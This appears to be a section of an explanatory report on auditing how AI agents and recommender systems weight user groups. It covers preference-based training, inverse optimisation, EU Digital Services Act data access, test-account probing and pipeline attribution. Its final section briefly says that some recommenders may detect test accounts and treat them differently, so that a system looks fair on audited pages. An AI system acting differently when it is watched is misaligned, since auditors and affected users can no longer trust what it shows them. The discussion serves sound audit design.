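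The formula works for goods that can be divided finely, such as the size of a loan. Hu and Chen say it also applies to yes-or-no decisions, with $m_i$ as the whole gain from a yes. But those weights make every yes equally valuable, so they would fit the opposite decisions just as well. If one applicant would gain 4 from a loan and another 2, the formula gives the second twice the weight of the first, whichever one gets the loan. If the agent approves the first and rejects the second, we can infer only that the first applicant's weight is at least half the second's. Narrowing that range requires many decisions about people with different gains, together with a model of the agent's errors, as in the PROGRESA audit.

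### How pooled training sets the weights

Wojtowicz and colleagues study how people's preferences shape an agent, and their results help explain where a chatbot's group weights come from. They assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the prompts in training resemble those in use. Under these assumptions, they show that a model fitted to everybody's picks does as well for each person, on average, as a lottery that answers each prompt by drawing a rater at random and following that rater's choice. If a company doubles a group's share of its raters, it doubles the chance that a member of the group decides the lottery's answer. Its choice of raters therefore sets the groups' weights, even if nobody thinks of it that way.

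A group's share of the draws is different from the weight given to its gains. Suppose that 90 of 100 raters each gain 1 from concise answers and the other 10 each lose 20, in a unit that means the same for everybody. With equal weights, concise answers would be rejected, because the total loss of 200 exceeds the total gain of 90. But the majority picks them 73 per cent of the time and the minority almost never, so the lottery chooses them 66 per cent of the time. An analyst who fitted group weights to these decisions would find that a gain to someone in the majority counts at least 2.2 times as much as an equal gain to someone in the minority. The lottery result applies to a chatbot that uses the fitted reward directly. Further tuning with a small penalty, as in the earlier example where 58 per cent became 96, would raise the share of concise answers above 99 per cent.

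Wojtowicz and colleagues also fitted a separate reward function to each of 2,387 people who had compared AI answers, and calculated how various rules would treat them. Pooled training and maximising the equally weighted sum of their rewards both left some people worse off than choosing answers at random. Since these are calculations from fitted preferences, they don't show how any particular chatbot treats its users.

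None of these studies learns group rewards by IRL and then estimates how much a deployed agent weights them. Björkegren and colleagues estimate weights from real decisions but measure gains with an experiment, while Wojtowicz and colleagues infer rewards from choices but set the weights themselves. Combining the two approaches would add a source of error, because the fit would treat estimated group rewards as known. Random errors in a group's estimated gains make the agent's decisions seem to follow those gains less closely, which pulls the group's estimated weight towards zero. If the errors vary as much as the true gains, the estimated weight falls by roughly half. An agent that counts everyone equally could then seem to neglect a small group, whose rewards are the hardest to estimate. Björkegren and colleagues' results hardly changed when they applied a statistical correction for this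 problem, but their gains came from thousands of households in a randomised trial.

### What the fit leaves out

The estimated weights also include the influence of anyone left out of the sum. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to A, B and the platform's operator, who earns a commission that rises in proportion to A's enjoyment because A's members buy what they like. Leaving the operator out makes A's weight look twice as large as B's. The analyst can correct this by adding the commission to the sum as if the operator were another group, but only if the log includes decisions in which A's enjoyment and the commission did not rise or fall together.

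Leaving out an outcome can be just as misleading. When Björkegren and colleagues dropped consumption from the PROGRESA fit, the implied weights were close to the raw ranking. An analyst who had measured only health and schooling would therefore have concluded that officials favoured indigenous households for their own sake. The method assumes that unmeasured outcomes either didn't change or didn't matter to the officials. Households also shared money with neighbours outside the programme. This would distort the weights if some groups shared more than others, and the experiment couldn't measure whether they did.

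Correlated traits cause a different error. If a policy discriminates by race and the analyst lets the weights depend only on income, the estimated effect of income will include some of the effect of race. Björkegren and colleagues recommend including any trait that might have mattered, either because it should have or because people suspect bias. Some traits are hard to record. If officials favoured households that seemed needy, and those households spent more of the money on food, the analyst could wrongly infer that the officials valued food consumption when they were concerned about need.

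The agent's beliefs may also be wrong. For example, an agent might give A and B equal weight and split a slot evenly between them because it expects the slot to be worth 3 to each. If the slot is really worth only 1 to B, the analyst will infer that B's weight is three times A's. Björkegren and colleagues still consider such results useful, because officials who learn what weights their policy implies can change it. With a recommender, the auditor may be able to read its predictions of how much each group will enjoy an item and fit the weights twice. Weights based on the predictions describe what the recommender is aiming at, and weights based on actual gains describe how its decisions serve the groups.

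### Objectives that are not weighted sums

An agent may follow a rule that no fixed set of weights can describe. Suppose it has 100 identical slots, each worth 3 to group A or 1 to group B, and tries to make the worse-off group as well off as possible. It gives 25 slots to A and 75 to B, so each group gets a total value of 75. Because both groups receive slots, the agent looks indifferent about who gets each one, and an analyst assuming fixed weights infers that B's weight is three times A's.

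The two explanations predict different behaviour when the gains change. If each slot becomes worth 6 to A, an agent that always takes its best option and gives B three times A's weight will give every slot to A. An agent that protects the worse-off group will instead cut A's share to about 14 slots, because A needs fewer to stay level with B. An analyst who refits the weights to this second agent's choices would find that B's weight had risen to six times A's. If the fitted weights shift whenever the gains do, that suggests the agent isn't maximising a fixed weighted sum.

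Hu and Chen describe protecting the worst-off person as giving them a weight of 1 and everyone else 0, so the weights change as soon as someone else becomes the worst-off. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that an agent that maximises a weighted sum but may not let anyone fall below a set floor behaves as if its weights were $w_n+\eta_n$. The extra weight $\eta_n$ is positive only for people who would otherwise fall below the floor. The same holds for groups, so an analyst who suspects a floor can fit the weights separately for periods when a group is close to it and periods when the group is well above it.

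Sometimes no weights can explain even a single decision. Suppose an agent can give groups A and B rewards of 10 and 0, 0 and 10, or 4 and 4, and it chooses 4 and 4. If the weights add up to 1, the weighted sum for that option is always 4, while the better of the other two has a weighted sum of at least 5. An agent that maximizes a weighted sum would therefore never choose 4 and 4, but an agent that maximizes the worse-off group's reward would.

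Rules about equal treatment can be harder still to express as weights. Hu and Chen show that tightening such a rule, for example a limit on the gap between two groups' error rates, can reduce the number of favourable decisions in both groups. It also makes the classifier perform worse on its training objective. An agent that maximises a weighted sum of the two groups' and the developer's interests, with positive weights on each, would never choose a change that leaves all three worse off.

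### Agents that decide badly

So far we have assumed that the agent pursues its objective well, apart from random errors. But an agent that is systematically bad at serving one group may look as if it doesn't care about that group. *Outperformance Inverse Optimization* (Kitaoka, 2026) addresses a version of this problem. Inverse optimisation, a close relative of IRL, searches for weights under which the observed decisions are the best available. If no such weights exist, it produces what Kitaoka calls compromise weights, which partly fit the agent's mistakes.

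Suppose an agent can choose a plan that gives group A a reward of 9 and group B a reward of 4, or one that gives A 5 and B 7. It weights A at 0.7 and B at 0.3, so it chooses the first plan, but it carries the plan out badly, and A gets only 6 while B still gets 4. A standard method picks the weights that minimise the gap between the best available weighted total and the observed one. The gap is smallest when A's weight is 0.43, so the analyst would conclude that the agent cares less about A than about B, when it actually cares more than twice as much about A.

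Kitaoka's method compares the best available total with the best total among options that are at least as good as the observed result for every group:

$$\ell(w)=\max_{x}\,w^{\top}x-\max_{x\,\ge\,x_{\text{obs}}}w^{\top}x.$$

Here $x$ lists what each group gets from an option. The plan that gives A 9 and B 4 is at least as good for both groups as the 6 and 4 they got. The loss is therefore zero whenever that plan is the best overall, which holds for any weight on A of at least 0.43. That range includes the true weight of 0.7, but also a weight of 1, which would mean ignoring B.

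In one set of tests, Kitaoka took the best solutions to simulated packing problems, each with 20 to 100 components, and gave every component a 20 per cent chance of being lowered by one unit. A simple search procedure using the new loss found weights whose solutions matched or beat every observed decision in 76 to 98 per cent of runs, depending on the number of components. With the standard loss, the same procedure did so in at most 16 per cent of runs. Across five kinds of problem and three search procedures, the new loss did better than the standard loss in 14 of 15 comparisons, including all six that used real citation data.

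These tests measured whether the inferred weights lead to better decisions, which is Kitaoka's aim. They did not measure how close the inferred weights are to those behind the original decisions. The method is therefore better suited to improving an agent than to finding out whom it favours. An auditor can still use the idea behind it. If some available decision would have given A more without taking anything from B, that part of A's loss was a mistake under any weights that give A positive weight.

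The method can't explain the choice of 4 and 4 in the last example, because no weights make that option, or any option better for both groups, the best available. In other problems, equal weights fit too easily. Suppose an agent divides ten slots, each worth 1 to whichever group gets it. With equal weights, every way of using all ten slots has the same total, so equal weights fit perfectly even if the agent gives all ten to A.

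## What does an audit of a deployed system require?

To estimate how a live recommender weights its user groups, an auditor needs to know, for each screen, which items the system could have shown, which it did show, how the user responded, which group the user belongs to, and whether the selection involved any randomness.

Suppose the system showed group B documentaries on 20 of 100 screens. If a documentary was available for every screen, the system chose one 20% of the time, which suggests that it gives little weight to B's liking for documentaries. If one was available for only 25 screens, the system chose one 80% of the time, which suggests that it gives that liking a lot of weight. A log of displayed items would be the same in both cases.

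Without users' responses, the auditor can see that groups get different items but not whether each group gets what it wants. The log should therefore record when users leave and return as well as what they click, and include survey answers from a sample of each group. It also needs an anonymous identifier for each user, so that the auditor doesn't mistake the behaviour of a few heavy users for that of the whole group.

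Random variation in what a system shows separates the effect of an item from the system's reasons for showing it. If the recommender shows documentaries only to people who already watch them, an auditor can't tell from the log how anyone else would react. A service can fix this by filling a small share of screens at random, but small groups need a larger share. With 1 per cent of screens randomised, a group that sees 2 million screens a month gets 20,000 random ones, enough to measure a choice share to within about 0.7 percentage points. A group that sees 20,000 screens gets only 200 random ones, and the margin is about 7 points.

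### Questions a log can answer

*A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) sorts audit questions into three kinds. Associational questions are about what goes together, such as whether B's screens contain fewer documentaries than A's. An auditor can answer them from any log with group labels. Interventional questions are about what would happen after a change, for example if B's members started rating documentaries higher. Answering them takes an experiment, or random variation already in the log. Counterfactual questions are about whether today's screen would have been different if a particular user had given other ratings last month and everything else had stayed the same. To answer them, the auditor has to rerun the system on an edited history.

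Sharma and colleagues are mainly interested in how much control users have. Their measure of "reachability" is the highest probability of getting item $j$ that a user can bring about by changing their own ratings over the next $k$ steps:

$$\max_{f_1,\dots,f_k}\;P(\text{system recommends } j \text{ at step } t+k \mid \text{user rates by } f_1,\dots,f_k).$$

Each $f$ is a rule for rating whatever the system shows. If no ratings would have led the system to show documentaries to B's members, the narrow range of films they were shown can't be attributed to their own behaviour. High reachability is weaker evidence that the system treats users well, because a user may have to rate films dishonestly to get the one they want.

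A second measure, instability, is the most that one user's ratings can change another user's recommendations. In tests on a million film ratings, a simple recommender that represents each user and film by a short list of numbers gave users more reach than a recurrent neural network did, but was less stable.

An auditor can estimate these measures without seeing inside the system, by making small random changes to the ratings and watching the output. This worked as well for instability as using the system's internal calculations, but yielded smaller gains for reachability. The auditor still needs to be able to feed altered ratings into the system and, for questions about the past, to retrain it.

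### Who can get the data

| | Insider | Regulator in the EU | Vetted researcher in the EU | Outsider with test accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options the system could have shown | Yes, if the company logs them | On request, if needed to check compliance | Can ask, if relevant to a systemic risk | No |
| Items shown | Yes | On request | On request | Only to the test accounts |
| Users' responses | Yes | On request | On request | No, the responses are scripted |
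| Group membership | What users state or the company infers | What the company holds | What the company holds, with a legal basis | The auditor invents it |
| Random variation | Can run new experiments | Results of past tests | Results of past tests | Can vary the accounts' behaviour |

The two middle columns depend on the *Digital Services Act* (2022), the EU's main law on online platforms. Article 27 requires platforms to state the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms and conditions, and to explain why the system suggests what it does. According to *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields, platforms must state the relative importance of parameters such as watch history and location but need not list every parameter. These statements describe what goes into a ranking, so they don't reveal how much each group's benefit counts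 in it.

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to have an independent audit every year. According to the Council of the European Union, they must publish the audit reports and their own yearly assessments of "systemic risks", the Act's term for large-scale harms. The audits check whether a platform complies with the Act, which doesn't require anyone to estimate a recommender's objective or break it down by group. No published audit, under the Act or elsewhere, seems to estimate how a deployed recommender weights its user groups. The nearest equivalent is the study of Mexico's PROGRESA programme, where officials ranked households and a randomised trial measured the gains.

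Article 40 of the DSA lets regulators demand data "necessary to monitor and assess compliance", as quoted in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, and they may use it only for that purpose. Researchers can apply for "vetted" status, which lets them request internal data to study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them. The rule covers services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) from Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator. Coimisiún na Meán decides on requests to platforms established in Ireland. It expects so many that it encourages researchers elsewhere in the EU to apply through their own national regulator first, according to its *Vetted Researcher Data Access* page.

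The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which is now in force. Its examples of data that researchers may request include profile information, each person's history of what they saw and how they responded, the data behind personalised recommendations, and the results of A/B tests, which compare versions of a service on random samples of users. These examples cover most of what an audit of group weights needs. They don't include candidate items that the recommender didn't show, but the list isn't exhaustive, so a researcher could ask for them.

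A platform can't automatically refuse a data request on commercial grounds, but it can ask the regulator to amend the request if the data don't exist. If the platform never ran a randomised experiment on a small group, a researcher studying that group may have no experimental results to request, and the regulation describes no way to order a new experiment. The researcher also has to link the study to a systemic risk. A suspicion that a recommender discriminates against a minority might be enough, but curiosity about whom it favours wouldn't be.

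### Probing from outside

Anyone can open an account and see what a platform shows it. *AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025) automated this for TikTok. Its software runs the app on a phone, turns each video's description and sound into text, and uses a language model to score how closely the video matches a chosen topic and how negative it is. In the full design, the software uses reinforcement learning to learn which of five actions, such as liking or reposting, best steers the feed towards that content. This would take thousands of videos per topic, and TikTok's bot detection interfered, so the researchers tested a simpler rule. The account liked every video that scored above a threshold and skipped the rest. It continued until it had seen at least 100 videos and liked four of the last ten, then scrolled through 50 more without liking any.

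After about 100 videos, an account that liked pet videos was getting three times as many of them as a control account that only scrolled, and one that liked sports videos was getting twice as many of those as the control. Liking sad videos regardless of topic made no clear difference, but an account that liked sad videos about mental health got twice as many of them as the control once it had reached its target, and three times as many by the end.

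These ratios come from one run per topic and a single control. Le and colleagues didn't measure how much two identical accounts would differ by chance, so a ratio of two is weaker evidence than it seems. The software also made mistakes. On 126 videos that the researchers labelled by hand, it got the topic right 81 per cent of the time and the sentiment 78 per cent.

The bigger limitation for group weights is that a scripted account gets no enjoyment from what it is shown, so the experiment shows that likes steer TikTok's feed but not whether anyone is better off. The tool in *Why am I seeing this* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) has the same limitation. It lets ordinary users compare the advertisements shown to invented people who differ mainly in one trait, such as age or income. If the invented older people see fewer clips, the service may be neglecting older users or giving them what they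 want.

Real users can supply the missing responses by donating their data, for instance through a browser plug-in. Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, warn that volunteers are rarely representative and that it is often impossible to collect everything that shaped an old account's recommendations. An outsider could combine the two methods, estimating each group's rewards from donated data and using test accounts to see how the feed reacts to changes, but neither method reveals which items the system rejected.

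### Which part of the system decided?

Large recommenders usually work in stages. Several programs, called retrieval routes, each propose a few hundred items. Another step merges and trims the proposals, and a ranker orders the items that remain. Weights fitted to the final screen describe the combined effect of all the stages, so a company that wants to treat a group better still has to find out which stage to change.

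*FunnelAudit* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces individual recommendations back through a pipeline of this kind. In its main example, the film *Mary Poppins* is missing from a user's top ten. Seven of the nine routes proposed it, but the ranker placed it fifteenth. Switching off one of the two routes that didn't propose it changes nothing on its own. With three other routes off, the film is still missing, but switching this route off as well brings it up to sixth, because the route had been supporting rival films that took places in the merged list.

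In their scheme, a route is responsible for an outcome if switching it off would reverse the outcome, possibly after other changes that leave the outcome unchanged. Its degree of responsibility is $1/(1+n)$, where $n$ is the smallest number of other changes needed, so the route in the example scores 0.25.

Li and colleagues applied this to 258,809 cases in which a user later chose a particular item, taken from three public datasets of film ratings, beauty reviews and shop purchases. By switching off one component at a time, they found between 0.4 and 7.5 per cent of the responsible components, depending on the dataset and the method of merging. For 90 to 98 per cent of the missing items, no combination of switches brought the item back. The ranker may have excluded many of those items, but they didn't audit it.

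The simple test's success rate is low partly because responsibility is defined broadly. The definition includes a route that matters only after three others are off, even though removing that route alone wouldn't help this user. Someone deciding what to fix may care most about the single-switch result and use the wider search to learn which routes back each other up.

Li and colleagues didn't compare user groups, but an auditor could do so by running the same analysis on the items that each group wanted but missed, and counting where the system lost them. This requires rerunning the system with every combination of routes switched on or off (512 combinations for nine routes), which in practice requires insider access. The study used pipelines that the researchers rebuilt from published designs, so its percentages don't describe any company's service.

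### When the platform publishes its code

Twitter (now X) published much of its recommendation code in March 2023. The release included the weights that its ranking formula gave to predicted actions, such as 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply. These two weights match the 27-to-1 ratio that Epstein and colleagues cite in their study of users' values. Twitter did not release the trained models that make the predictions or the data used to train them. The 2023 weights may also no longer apply.

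Even with the exact weights, an auditor would need to know each group's rewards to tell which groups the formula serves. A post that a user has a 20 per cent chance of liking and no chance of replying to scores 0.10 on those two actions. A post with a 2 per cent chance of each scores 0.28 and ranks higher. If group A replies to posts it enjoys and group B replies to posts that annoy it, the same formula gives A more of what it wants and B less.

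Inferring an objective from the system's decisions would also show whether the live service follows the published formula. Later stages may filter or reorder the results, and the predictions may be worse for some groups than for others. Published weights can also go out of date. Facebook once gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a like and later backed away from this, according to Meßmer and Degeling.

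### Telling people what the audit found

A list of fitted weights means little to the people affected. They need to know what the system trades for what, how uncertain the estimate is, what it assumes, and at least one decision that would have gone the other way. Suppose an auditor has measured benefits by what people would pay for an item. A report on the shared slot from the last section might read:

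> When both groups want the slot, the recommender gives £1 of benefit to group B about the same weight as 50p of benefit to group A. The data fit anything from 30p to 70p. We assume that a pound matters equally to both groups and that last year's choices show what people want. On 3 March the recommender gave the slot to an item worth £4 to group A. A system that weighted the groups equally would have chosen an available item worth £5 to group B.

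The example decision holds across the whole range, since even at 70p B's item counts for only £3.50, but some other assumptions would change it. If a pound matters half as much to B's members as to A's, the 50p becomes £1 and the recommender treats the groups equally. The auditor should report this, because the log doesn't show how much a pound matters to each group and readers may have views on it.

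Li and colleagues' method produces similar evidence. For each responsible component, it records the last run of the system before the outcome changes and the first run after, so that someone else can repeat them.

Meßmer and Degeling recommend involving representatives of affected groups from the planning stage, including people who don't use the platform. They warn of "audit-washing", in which a company uses an audit to make its practices look legitimate. They also report that critics faulted an audit of Pymetrics, a company that screens job candidates, because Pymetrics had funded the researchers and the audit covered only technical questions. An audit of group weights could face similar criticism if the audited company chose the groups.

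### Sensitive groups

The groups most at risk of poor treatment are often defined by ethnicity, religion, health or sexuality. A platform might not record these traits, and European data protection law treats data about them as special categories. Vetted researchers who request such data must provide a risk assessment and show a legal basis for using it. The regulator can require the researchers to analyse the data in a secure environment, without receiving a copy.

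If the platform doesn't hold group labels, the auditor can ask a sample of users or guess group membership from behaviour. Guessing creates sensitive records about people who never disclosed their membership, and wrong guesses distort the comparison between groups. Suppose two equally large groups choose documentaries 73 and 27 per cent of the time, and the guessed labels are right for 80 per cent of each group, regardless of what its members watch. The apparent shares are then 64 and 36 per cent, and the estimated weights shrink from ±1.0 to about ±0.57. If the guesses depend on viewing habits, the audit can instead overstate the difference, because the auditor has partly sorted people by the behaviour under study.

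The results can be sensitive too. A high reward for videos about an illness suggests that the users have it, and in a group of a dozen people a published average may expose individuals. An auditor can merge small groups or withhold their figures, but then the report lacks separate results for some of the people it was meant to protect. Recruiting more volunteers from those groups is slower, but the auditor then doesn't have to choose between protecting their privacy and reporting their results.

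### Users and operators who know about the audit

People who know that their clicks shape the feed may click to influence it. Suppose B's members would choose documentaries 73 per cent of the time if they considered only what they wanted to watch, but choose them 85 per cent of the time to teach the recommender. An auditor who ignores this will estimate B's reward weight on documentaries as 1.7 instead of 1.0. B then appears to gain 1.7 times as much from each documentary as it really does, so the auditor will infer from the same recommendations a group weight for B only about 0.6 times the true one, and will overstate how much the recommender neglects B.

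Users can also interfere with one another's recommendations. In Sharma and colleagues' tests of the simpler recommender, most pairs of users had an instability close to 0 or 1, so a hostile user could change the other person's recommendations either hardly at all or almost completely. A few coordinated accounts could therefore make a group look badly served, and a supplier could do something similar by listing the same product many times.

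Operators have more to gain from changing their behaviour. Meßmer and Degeling note that some recommenders may be able to detect test accounts and treat them differently. A company that knows an audit will cover the shared slot could favour B there and make up for it on pages nobody is checking. Auditors can make this harder by choosing pages and dates without notice and by comparing what test accounts are shown with data donated by real users. If the two differ, auditors still have to rule out ordinary differences between scripts and people before accusing the operator.
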